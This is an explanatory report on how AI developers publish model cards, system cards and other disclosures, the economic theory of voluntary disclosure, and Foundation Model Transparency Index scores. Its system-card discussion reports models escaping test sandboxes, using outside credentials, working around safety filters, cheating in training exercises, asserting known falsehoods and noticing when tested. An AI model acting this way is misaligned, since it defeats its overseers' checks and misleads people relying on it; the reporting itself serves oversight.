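# Costs and benefits of external transparency reporting by AI developers

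## What do AI developers publish, and who uses it?

AI developers publish documents about the models they release and about their own practices. A typical document describes what a model can do, how the company tested it for dangerous abilities and what safeguards the company added. Others explain the company's safety rules, training data or an accident. This is called transparency reporting, and "external" reporting is the part that goes to people outside the company: the public, customers, investors and regulators. The practice grew out of a 2018 proposal for a form of one or two pages. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more than 200 pages with a single release. By then, California and the European Union had made some of this reporting compulsory.

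### From a two-page form to a 200-page report

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and seven colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a short record called a model card. Eight of the nine worked at Google. They wrote that people who wanted to use a trained model had almost no information about it. Commercial face recognition, for example, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and faults of this sort were discovered only after the products were in use. A model card has nine sections. The first three identify the model, state its intended use and list the factors that could change how well it works. The next four explain the choice of metrics, describe the test data and the training data, and give the results. The last two cover ethical questions and any remaining warnings or advice.

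"Factors" is the least obvious heading and the most important one. It covers the groups of people, instruments and environments for which a model's performance might vary. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends giving test results for each group separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate in one group. Its sample card for a smile detector broke the errors down by age and sex. When the detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A buyer could conclude that the model was good enough for finding smiling faces in holiday photos, but perhaps not for much else.

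Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for seven kinds of reader, including engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek redress. They explained only briefly why a company would publish one. Cards would help users make better choices, and would let them compare models once cards became standard. Companies did not have to disclose proprietary training techniques, and the paper's second example, a card for a commercial detector of abusive comments, described the training data as proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and suggested outside audits as one complement.

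The datasheet, an idea from the electronics industry, is a document like the model card but for datasets. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), it describes a dataset's characteristics, how it was collected and processed, and what it is for. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) gives the datasheet's audience as the people who make a dataset and the people who use it. The model card spread further, largely through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, point out that engineers there write cards for the models they upload and read cards for the models they build on.

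System cards came from the observation that people use a model as part of a product, which adds an interface, filters and connections to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, 2025) compares a model on its own to an engine without a car. It credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use the name for a long test report on a new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and Google has kept the term model card.

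Even a single company can use the names inconsistently. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Four days later, a new entry in that document's changelog referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card", which is also titled System Card.

### Six kinds of document

Here, "model card" means a short, structured document about one model, and "system card" means the longer report published with a major release, which covers capability tests, risk tests and safeguards. Four other kinds of document also affect a developer's costs and benefits.

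A frontier AI framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic has two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to test models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. A training-data summary is a public, high-level description of the datasets behind a model. A California law, AB 2013, has required these summaries for generative AI since January 2026. An incident report describes what went wrong with a model, such as its breaking out of a test environment, and how the company responded.

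Securities filings are the oldest of the six, and AI is only one of their subjects. A publicly traded company must describe its business, finances and risks to the securities regulator in filings that investors read. AI laboratories were outside this system while they were private. Anthropic completed its stock market listing in November 2026, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news digest. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, argues that traditional financial filings are too narrow for judging a company's AI prospects, since investors also want to know who in the company oversees AI and how exposed the company is to new regulation and liability.

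| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Main readers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | With the model | Engineers who build on the model | Usually nobody |
| System card | The developer's staff, sometimes with passages by outside testers | With a major release; corrections follow | Business customers, researchers, journalists, regulators | Outside testers, for selected questions |
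| Frontier AI framework | The company's safety, policy and legal staff | Ahead of the models it governs, with revisions | Regulators, researchers, rival developers | Regulators, where a law applies |
| Training-data summary | The developer | Around a model's release | Copyright owners, customers, regulators | No routine audit |
| Incident report | The company, occasionally outside investigators | After the event | Regulators, affected firms, the public | Regulators or invited investigators, if anyone |
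| Securities filing | Management and its lawyers | Before a listing, then on a fixed calendar | Investors and analysts | Auditors, for the financial statements |

Partnership on AI describes these documents as tools for different audiences. In practice the audiences overlap, since a fund manager can read a system card and a plaintiff's lawyer can read all of the documents.

The last column of the table shows few outside checks, and those that exist can be narrow. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, contributed a section to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. METR worked without pay and had ten business days of access for its capability tests. It drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. The section provides useful evidence on whether the model was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it is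 far from an audit of the card. METR stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Some corrections come from the developer itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the only data the company had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, was the public training puzzles. The changelog records that Anthropic had also trained on the public test puzzles, a mistake that an outsider would have struggled to find. The published scores came from a separate set of puzzles that Anthropic had not trained on.

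### One system card from cover to cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is a typical example of a long system card. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for customers Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI's system cards are shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" and OpenAI's stingy by comparison.

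The document opens with a four-page summary, five pages of contents and a three-page introduction, which describes the training data in less than a page. Chapter 2 has 31 pages on the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for, which cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. It is followed by 14 pages on cybersecurity, 18 on how the model handles harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political bias, and 13 on the model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The longest chapter, at 49 pages, is the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends when nobody has spelled out every rule. The rest is 27 pages on the model's possible welfare, 40 on capabilities, and an appendix.

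A customer would probably start with the capabilities chapter near the back, which has results for coding, legal work, healthcare and office documents. Anthropic reports that the new model matches or exceeds its predecessor on agentic coding at roughly half the cost per task. The warnings may be more useful. Fable's filters will block some harmless requests, and under pressure the model follows an operator's instruction to assert something it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges the harm to be low. This matters to a firm that plans to offer the model to its own clients, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe how adopters use such limitations to decide where a person must check the output. For buyers who will not read 200 pages per supplier, *Model Cards*, by the project Free Systems, presents several laboratories' cards as trading cards so that visitors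 can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

The opening chapters are the most useful to a regulator. Anthropic names the framework it intends to use to comply with Californian and European rules, and identifies Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider in the European Economic Area, so a European authority knows whom to contact. It concludes that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An official can compare each of these statements with the framework, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, so the official still relies largely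 on the company's interpretation of its own tests.

Journalists look for what got worse or went wrong, and the summary includes examples. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for a test, to read files outside it. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters in rare cases. Coverage of the next release, in November 2026, suggests how the press uses such material. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with engineering feats, problems in black-hole physics and a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered some of this, and also reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios,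 against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The article added that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Specialist readers also dispute the findings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reviewed the November card chapter by chapter. He accepted its judgment on biological weapons but rejected its conclusion on automated research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. He acknowledged that METR's figure referred to a different internal model. He could make this argument only because two organisations had published on the same question.

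A rival laboratory learns how its models compare on dozens of benchmarks, many of them public ones that it can run itself. It also gets a list of things to test for, such as the ways the model cheated in its training exercises. It learns much less about how to build the model. Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and mentions deduplication and a web crawler. Its description includes no quantities or dataset names.

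### Voluntary or mandatory, public or private, model or company

A single system card can mix disclosures that the law requires with others that the company chose to make. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a frontier model, and lets them include it in a system card. A disclosure such as 27 pages on model welfare is voluntary. Required disclosures reveal less about a company's confidence than voluntary ones, because the company could be fined for not publishing them. Legal requirements are also changing. FORSMILE reports that New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce that state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, from January 2027.

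Some reporting never reaches the public. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the August 2026 Risk Report linked from Anthropic's card is redacted. Information that only a regulator sees cannot attract customers, and it is much less likely to help competitors.

Information about a model goes out of date faster than information about the company's governance, meaning who decides on a launch, by what thresholds, and who can object. Anthropic, for example, issued new cards on 1 and 22 September 2026 and had another major release on 9 November. Governance is also harder to check, because hardly anyone outside the company can find out who overruled whom at a launch meeting, whereas anyone with an account can rerun a public benchmark.

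A developer that publishes this information may gain customers, cheaper capital, compliance with the law, useful outside criticism, and some goodwill when a failure comes to light. But it must pay people to test and write, and its disclosures can help rivals and attackers, give evidence to copyright owners, create legal liability for statements that turn out false or misleading, and bring bad headlines about faults that nobody else would have found. Other people benefit too. Partnership on AI lists governments, insurers, civil society organisations and safety researchers among those who need good information from companies, and most of them don't pay the developer for it.

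## When does economic theory predict that a company will disclose?

Around 1980, economists showed that a company will voluntarily disclose how good its product is, even when the truth is unflattering, if it knows more about the product than its customers do and can prove what it knows. Buyers assume the worst of a company that keeps quiet, so keeping quiet makes sense only for the worst company. Economists call this unraveling. It depends on strict assumptions that AI developers mostly don't satisfy, and the way each assumption fails helps explain which facts a developer will publish and which it will withhold.

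### Why silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a sealed box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller may leave the label vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

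The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose that the quality of developers' models runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows its model's quality, so buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. If no developer publishes its model's quality, buyers pay 50 for every model. Developers with models above 50 can get a higher price by publishing, so they do. The remaining models are worth between 0 and 50, so buyers lower their offer for them to 25. Developers with models between 25 and 50 then publish too, the offer drops to 12.5, and this continues until only a developer whose model has a quality of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

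If every developer below some quality t stays silent, buyers pay t/2 for a silent developer's model. A developer just below t could get almost t by publishing. That is more than t/2 unless t is zero, so the developer would publish and the silent group could not last.

Buyers can work out the result of these rounds without experiencing them. Grossman stressed that buyers need no experience of the seller, only the ability to think through the seller's motives, and that the result holds even for a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but may not misreport them. As long as the buyer takes every report into account, the salesman ends up concealing nothing that matters to the purchase.

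Both proofs assume that publishing costs nothing and that buyers can verify what the company publishes, even if only after the sale. They also assume that buyers know the company has the information and understand what its silence means. Milgrom admitted that his version makes an extreme assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Grossman concluded that when all these assumptions hold, a law against lying is enough and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing.

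### When publishing costs something

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Smith gives a simplified version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides. The cost may be the expense of producing and checking the information, or a proprietary cost, which is the loss a firm suffers because rivals or opponents can use what it discloses.

Call the cost c. A developer that publishes now keeps its quality minus c, while a silent one still gets the average quality of the silent group. Let t be the quality at which a developer is indifferent between the two:

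t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Every developer below t stays silent. If publishing costs 10, developers below 20 stay silent and buyers pay them 10. The developer at 20 would also keep 10 if it published, so it has no reason to switch. If publishing costs 30, everyone below 60 stays silent, including some developers with better models than average. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes, because even a developer with a perfect model would keep no more than 50 after the cost, and buyers already pay 50 when everyone is silent.

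Silence is therefore weaker evidence of poor quality when publishing is expensive. Buyers in this example pay the silent companies what their models are worth on average, but can no longer tell a model worth 5 from one worth 55.

Verrecchia showed in later work that the threshold for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001), this is because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. Suppose a developer's tests are so noisy that the best result raises buyers' estimate only to 75 and the worst lowers it only to 25. With a disclosure cost of 10, the share of developers that stay silent doubles from 20% to 40%. A company with noisy safety tests therefore has less reason to publish the results, even if it has no wish to hide them.

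The other refinement is to account for investors' aversion to risk. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* sets out the original price equations, in which investors also lower the price to allow for uncertainty. Silence leaves investors more uncertain than a published figure does, so it lowers the price more when they are cautious.

### When buyers can't tell whether there is anything to report

Companies also withhold information that rivals couldn't use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it can't prove that.

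Go back to free disclosure, but suppose that only half of the developers have test results. Out of 100 developers, 50 have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 50. Of the other 50, those below a threshold t keep quiet. There are t/2 of them, and their average quality is also t/2. Buyers can't separate the two groups, so they pay every silent developer the same average:

price of a silent developer's model = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2)

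The developer at the threshold is indifferent between this price and t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives:

t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t = −100 + √20,000 ≈ 41.4

A developer whose tests show that its model is worth 20 can now sell it for 41.4 by not disclosing the result. About 71 of the 100 developers stay silent, and 21 of them are hiding a poor result. The other 50 silent developers lose an average of 8.6 each, because their models are worth 50 on average but also sell for 41.4.

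When disclosure is free, the threshold is always below the average, so a developer with above-average results still publishes. The threshold also depends heavily on what buyers believe. If they think that 90% of developers have results, it falls to about 24. If they think that half do, and publishing also costs 10, it rises to about 52.

| Situation | Developers with results stay silent below | Share of all developers silent | Price of a silent developer's model |
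|---|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, all have results | 0 | None | 0 |
| Cost of 10, all have results | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| Cost of 30, all have results | 60 | 60% | 30 |
| Cost of 50 or more, all have results | 100 | 100% | 50 |
| Free disclosure, 90% have results | 24.0 | 32% | 24.0 |
| Free disclosure, half have results | 41.4 | 71% | 41.4 |
| Cost of 10, half have results | 51.8 | 76% | 41.8 |

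*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of this literature, says that doubt about whether a company has information works like a disclosure cost. Cheaper reporting lowers disclosure costs but doesn't remove this doubt, which goes away when outsiders learn which tests the company ran.

Smith suggests a rule for choosing between the models. Cost is the more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information, for example when they redact contracts they must file with a regulator. Dye's model fits better when disclosure costs little and outsiders can't tell whether results exist, as with some drug trials. For AI, this suggests that the cost model fits training data, since every developer knows something about what it trained on, and that Dye's model fits internal incidents and unusual risk tests.

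### Can outsiders check and understand the results?

Grossman's examples show that some claims are easier to prove than others. A doctor can easily prove which medical school he attended and how many malpractice suits he faces. But he might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. He could quickly claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify that because "best" is too vague.

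An AI developer's score on a public benchmark is like the doctor's medical school, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. A conclusion that the model behaves as intended, or that it could not replace a rare weapons expert, is closer to the ulcer research, because it relies on private tests and judgement about what they mean. Outside testers such as METR provide some independent evidence on selected questions, but a customer can't check most of a system card's risk findings even after the sale. Dutta and Trueman (2002) studied a milder version of this problem, in which a manager can prove facts but not what they imply for the firm's value, and so can't be sure how investors will interpret them. Similarly, a developer that reports more sandbox escapes than last time can't be sure whether readers will infer that the model is more dangerous or that monitoring has improved.

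If buyers can't verify anything, unraveling never starts, because a good developer gains nothing by publishing claims that a bad one could also publish. Grossman's alternative was a warranty. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't have to explain his record, since only a lawyer who expects to win would offer those terms. A warranty works only if both sides can observe whether the product failed, and in Grossman's main proof the buyer can't influence the likelihood of failure. AI customers do influence it, through the instructions and permissions they give. A developer might still compensate a client whose files its model deletes, but a warranty against a catastrophe that hurts millions of strangers would be worth little, because no company could pay for the damage.

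Long disclosures cause a different problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of a salesman's facts, say 5 out of 40. The salesman reports the five most favourable. A sensible buyer assumes that the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five, so he isn't systematically deceived. But he can't distinguish a product with 35 decent results from one with 35 terrible ones. A customer with a 200-page system card is in much the same position, and the theory predicts that launch announcements will lead with the best results. Journalists and reviewers who read the whole card partly solve this problem by reporting the bad results.

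*Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a study of financial reports, finds that markets may react more positively to complex releases than to simple ones. This contradicts the common belief that companies mainly complicate bad news, so a long, complicated report is not proof that a company is hiding something.

Some buyers also don't treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose that a third of buyers offer a silent developer 50, as if silence meant nothing, while the rest remain sceptical. If the developer receives the average of their offers, every developer below 25 does better by staying silent, even if disclosure is free. Corporate buyers with security teams are probably sceptical, but someone who downloads a free chatbot may never have wondered whether a safety report exists.

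Unraveling also requires buyers to agree on what counts as good. De Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, accepts that unraveling occurs when customers are identical, but shows that a seller may reveal too little when customers' preferences differ and don't fit a single ranking. AI buyers differ in this way. One company wants a model that refuses borderline chemistry questions, while another regards each refusal as a fault. If a developer doesn't publish its refusal rate, neither company can conclude that the rate would have disappointed it.

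### Do buyers know that the results exist?

Many AI developers can plausibly claim that they never ran a particular test, or that it was inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Evaluations of whether a model could help make a weapon are often inconclusive too, so a developer that doesn't report them may not be hiding a bad result.

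A frontier AI framework can remove that explanation. If a company has publicly promised to run a set of tests before each release, outsiders know that it should have results, and a missing result looks bad. In the worked example, this moves the company from the row where half have results towards the first row of the table. The promise also limits the company's freedom to keep quiet later, which is a reason to take it more seriously than a general statement of principles. A vague promise, such as one to test "where appropriate", leaves outsiders unsure whether the company has results.

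A company can also avoid unfavorable results by not looking for them. Verrecchia's survey mentions work by Matthews and Postlewaite, who examined how a duty to report information affects a manager's incentive to gather it. A law that required developers to publish all results from dangerous-capability tests, but didn't require them to run the tests, would give them a reason to run fewer.

### What if the rivals are silent too?

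Grossman's argument applies even when no rival discloses, since buyers also think badly of a silent monopolist. In practice, though, an AI customer often has to choose one of a few suppliers. If all of them are silent about a risk, the customer may distrust them equally and still buy from one, so none of them loses sales to the others by staying silent. The developer with the best result can gain by publishing it if customers care and the extra sales cover the cost. A middling developer has little reason to go first. General silence can also persuade buyers that publishing is expensive, and they then think less badly of silent developers. In the example, when the cost of publishing rises from 10 to 50, the price of a silent developer's model also rises from 10 to 50.

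More publishers do not always mean more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosure is costly, one party's disclosure can replace another's, and that the audience can be worse off with more senders. Developers' reports overlap when they address a shared question, such as whether current models can help an amateur make a known weapon. If one laboratory publishes a detailed study, the others may avoid the expense of producing their own.

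Competitors also read the reports, and according to Smith's slides, their effect on disclosure depends mainly on whether good news for the company encourages or discourages them. News that a company has made great progress on its own technology may lead competitors to hold back, so publishing it helps the company with investors and against competitors. But news of strong demand for a kind of product that competitors also sell, or by extension of a training method that anyone could copy, encourages them to produce more, which gives the company a reason to withhold it.

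Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke another party into an action that harms the company. In some equilibria, the company publishes only moderate news. An AI developer could face this risk if it published a very strong result on a hacking test, which would impress customers but might also lead a regulator to impose restrictions.

### Who benefits from a report, and who pays for it

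The main argument for making companies publish is that they bear the cost of a report while other people get much of the benefit. Suppose that publishing costs 10 in staff time, and that a developer has a model of quality 16. Publishing would raise the model's price from 10 to 16, but this gain of 6 is less than the cost, so the developer doesn't publish. Buyers would pay that extra 6, so it is no gain to society as a whole. Suppose the report would also be worth 15 to researchers, regulators and rival laboratories that could check their own models for a fault it describes. Society would gain 15 and spend 10, but the developer receives none of the 15 and still won't publish.

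The threshold t = 2c does not depend on how much outsiders gain from the report, so economists can't rely on unraveling to make companies disclose information that matters mainly to third parties. Catastrophic risk is the clearest case. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought the model. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay more for a model with a better result, and a company that stays silent can charge almost as much.

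Smith notes that when a disclosure cost is proprietary, publication can benefit others even though it hurts the company. If a published method saves a rival a year of work, the publisher's lost advantage overstates the loss to society. Disclosure can also harm people outside the company, as when a report helps attackers.

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) came to the opposite conclusion about mandates, finding that companies left to themselves disclose too much. The worked example illustrates how. When publishing costs 10, 80% of developers publish, so the average cost across all developers is 8. Yet the average price is still 50, the same as if nobody published, because disclosure only shifts revenue from weaker developers to better ones. Smith observes that a firm in such a model would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose.

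Jovanovic argued that companies disclose too much even when the information has social as well as private value, and that the best policy is to subsidise sales made without disclosure. In the example, where disclosure costs 10, a subsidy of 40 per sale would be just enough to stop all disclosure. He warned that the results seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything.

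The two arguments apply to different parts of an AI developer's report. Capability scores mostly help a developer take customers from its rivals, so Jovanovic's objection to compulsory disclosure is persuasive for them. Incident reports and tests for catastrophic risk have large benefits for people other than the developer and its customers. In the simplest case, where a report does not affect which models people buy, publication is worthwhile when these outsiders gain more than the real cost of producing the report. This supports a narrow mandate that covers incidents and catastrophic-risk tests and lets developers decide whether to publish capability scores.

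Grossman also warned that if a law requires sellers to disclose every material fact, buyers will sue after any bad event and claim that the seller left something out. Sellers will protect themselves by publishing enormous amounts, which buyers must work through, and the disclosures may become too noisy to distinguish good sellers from bad. He allowed that a broad duty appears useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Buyers of AI models are in a similar position. Grossman asked readers to treat his case against mandates with "extreme caution" because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and costly disclosure also affects third parties.

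Disclosure can do damage even when a report costs nothing to produce. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, distinguish "hard" information, which a company can disclose, from "soft" information, which it can't. If a company publishes more hard information, its manager will work to improve the published figures at the expense of what the company can't disclose. For example, a laboratory that publishes its refusal rate every month may tune its model to refuse more test questions and spend less on safety culture, which it can't report as a figure.

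### Predictions that evidence can test

These models give several predictions about AI developers' behaviour.

- Information that rivals can use, such as the composition of training data, will be missing from the reports of strong and weak developers alike. Benchmark results, which rivals can reproduce anyway, will be common.
- When a law forces silent developers to publish, their results will be worse on average than the ones that others volunteered. In the example with a cost of 10, the silent group averages 10 and the publishers 60. If the newly published results turn out to be just as good, something other than quality explained the silence.
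- A developer will publish more results on a given risk once outsiders know that it has run the tests, for instance because an outside evaluator took part or because its framework promised them.
- Customers or investors will reward disclosure and mark down silence. If sales and share prices don't respond, the mechanism behind unraveling is absent, and companies that publish voluntarily must have other reasons.
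- A good reputation alone won't make a company publish more. In Dye's model, Smith shows, the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on the average quality that investors already expect. What counts is whether the news is better or worse than they expected.

The simple models also predict that companies will rarely volunteer bad news, which is wrong for ordinary companies. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often managers issue forecasts of bad news. Smith's explanations include that managers want a reputation for candour and fear being sued if they disclose the news late. Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to publish a higher estimate of catastrophic risk from its models is hard to explain by the price of the next sale, so any account of why AI developers report such things has to include longer-term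 motives such as legal duties.

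## What do the published reports contain, and what do they leave out?

Most AI developers publish benchmark scores, rules for using their models and some account of their safeguards. Few explain what data and how much computing power they used to train a model, or how people use it after release. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), in which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A foundation model is a large model that companies can adapt to many uses. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

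The 2025 edition came out that December and appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report published that October, still treated it as current.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 100 indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including data, human labour, computing power and money. The 30 "model" indicators cover its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, under what rules, and how the company handles problems after launch. To satisfy one indicator, for example, a company must list its five largest sources of licensed data. To satisfy another, it must say whether it measured how much its training data overlapped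 with the benchmarks it used to test the model. Each sufficient answer earns one point, and all points count equally.

In 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering these questions for their flagship model. Seven agreed, and most of the others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers considered six of the companies, including Anthropic and xAI, too important to leave out even though they hadn't submitted reports, so they compiled reports on them from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

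The index's first edition used only information that ten companies had already made public. Meta's Llama 2 scored highest and Amazon's Titan Text lowest, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to write their own reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Some of the new information was easy to provide, such as several companies' clarification that they had not paid people to create training data.

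### Did developers really become less open in 2025?

The scores of 58 and 41 can't be compared directly because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and nine stayed the same. Many also became stricter. A vague description of a model's abilities used to earn a point, but a developer now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. It also has to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible test.

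The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time and averaged about 22 points. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points, to 49, partly because the questions were harder.

Changes in scores between 2024 and 2025 varied widely by company. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its score may have fallen partly because the company was no longer answering the questions itself.

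Some regressions are real, because companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. The clearest example is AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, which in 2024 disclosed the computation (6 × 10²³ operations) and electricity (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) used to train its model, along with an estimate of the carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures for its new model, and wrote only that its computing suppliers had sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card explained how it caught and suspended people who misused the model, but its o3 system card contained much less detail on this.

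Other cases are less clear. Wan and colleagues count Meta as having partly regressed because it disclosed the type of chips it had used but no longer the number. But Meta also reported 7.38 million hours of chip time for Llama 4, which is arguably a better measure of the scale of the training than the number of chips. Mistral lost its point for open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download) because its flagship was now a closed model. That was a change of business strategy, although outsiders did lose access.

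Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% (14 of 19) to 30% (7 of 23). The researchers contacted a different mix of companies in 2025, but the change in the questions can't explain why half as many agreed.

### Which subjects do developers avoid?

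The table gives the share of indicators that companies satisfied on each subject in 2025.

| Subject | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Computing power and energy | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Products and customers that rely on the model | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
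| How the company obtained its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 57% | 43% | 71% |
| Release process and terms | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Safeguards for customers' products | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

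Scores are high for information that customers need to use a model, or that protects the developer. Every company published a log of changes and its terms of use, which also help to settle who is liable when something goes wrong. Scores are low for subjects where disclosure might harm a developer much more than silence does. Eight of the 13 companies satisfied none of the five indicators on the size and make-up of their training data, including its languages and subject areas. Only IBM disclosed where its licensed data came from, although journalists had reported on many licensing deals.

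Ten companies gave no figures for the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gas for Llama 4, or zero after counting its purchases of clean electricity. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, probably needed the most.

Developers now often explain why they withhold information. Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Google declined to disclose information for 30. It argued, for instance, that publishing details of its training data could help people poison that data, and that the industry had no standard way to measure environmental impact. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information for 33.

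The reports largely fit the theory that developers withhold what rivals can use and publish what rivals could find out anyway. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat theirs. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

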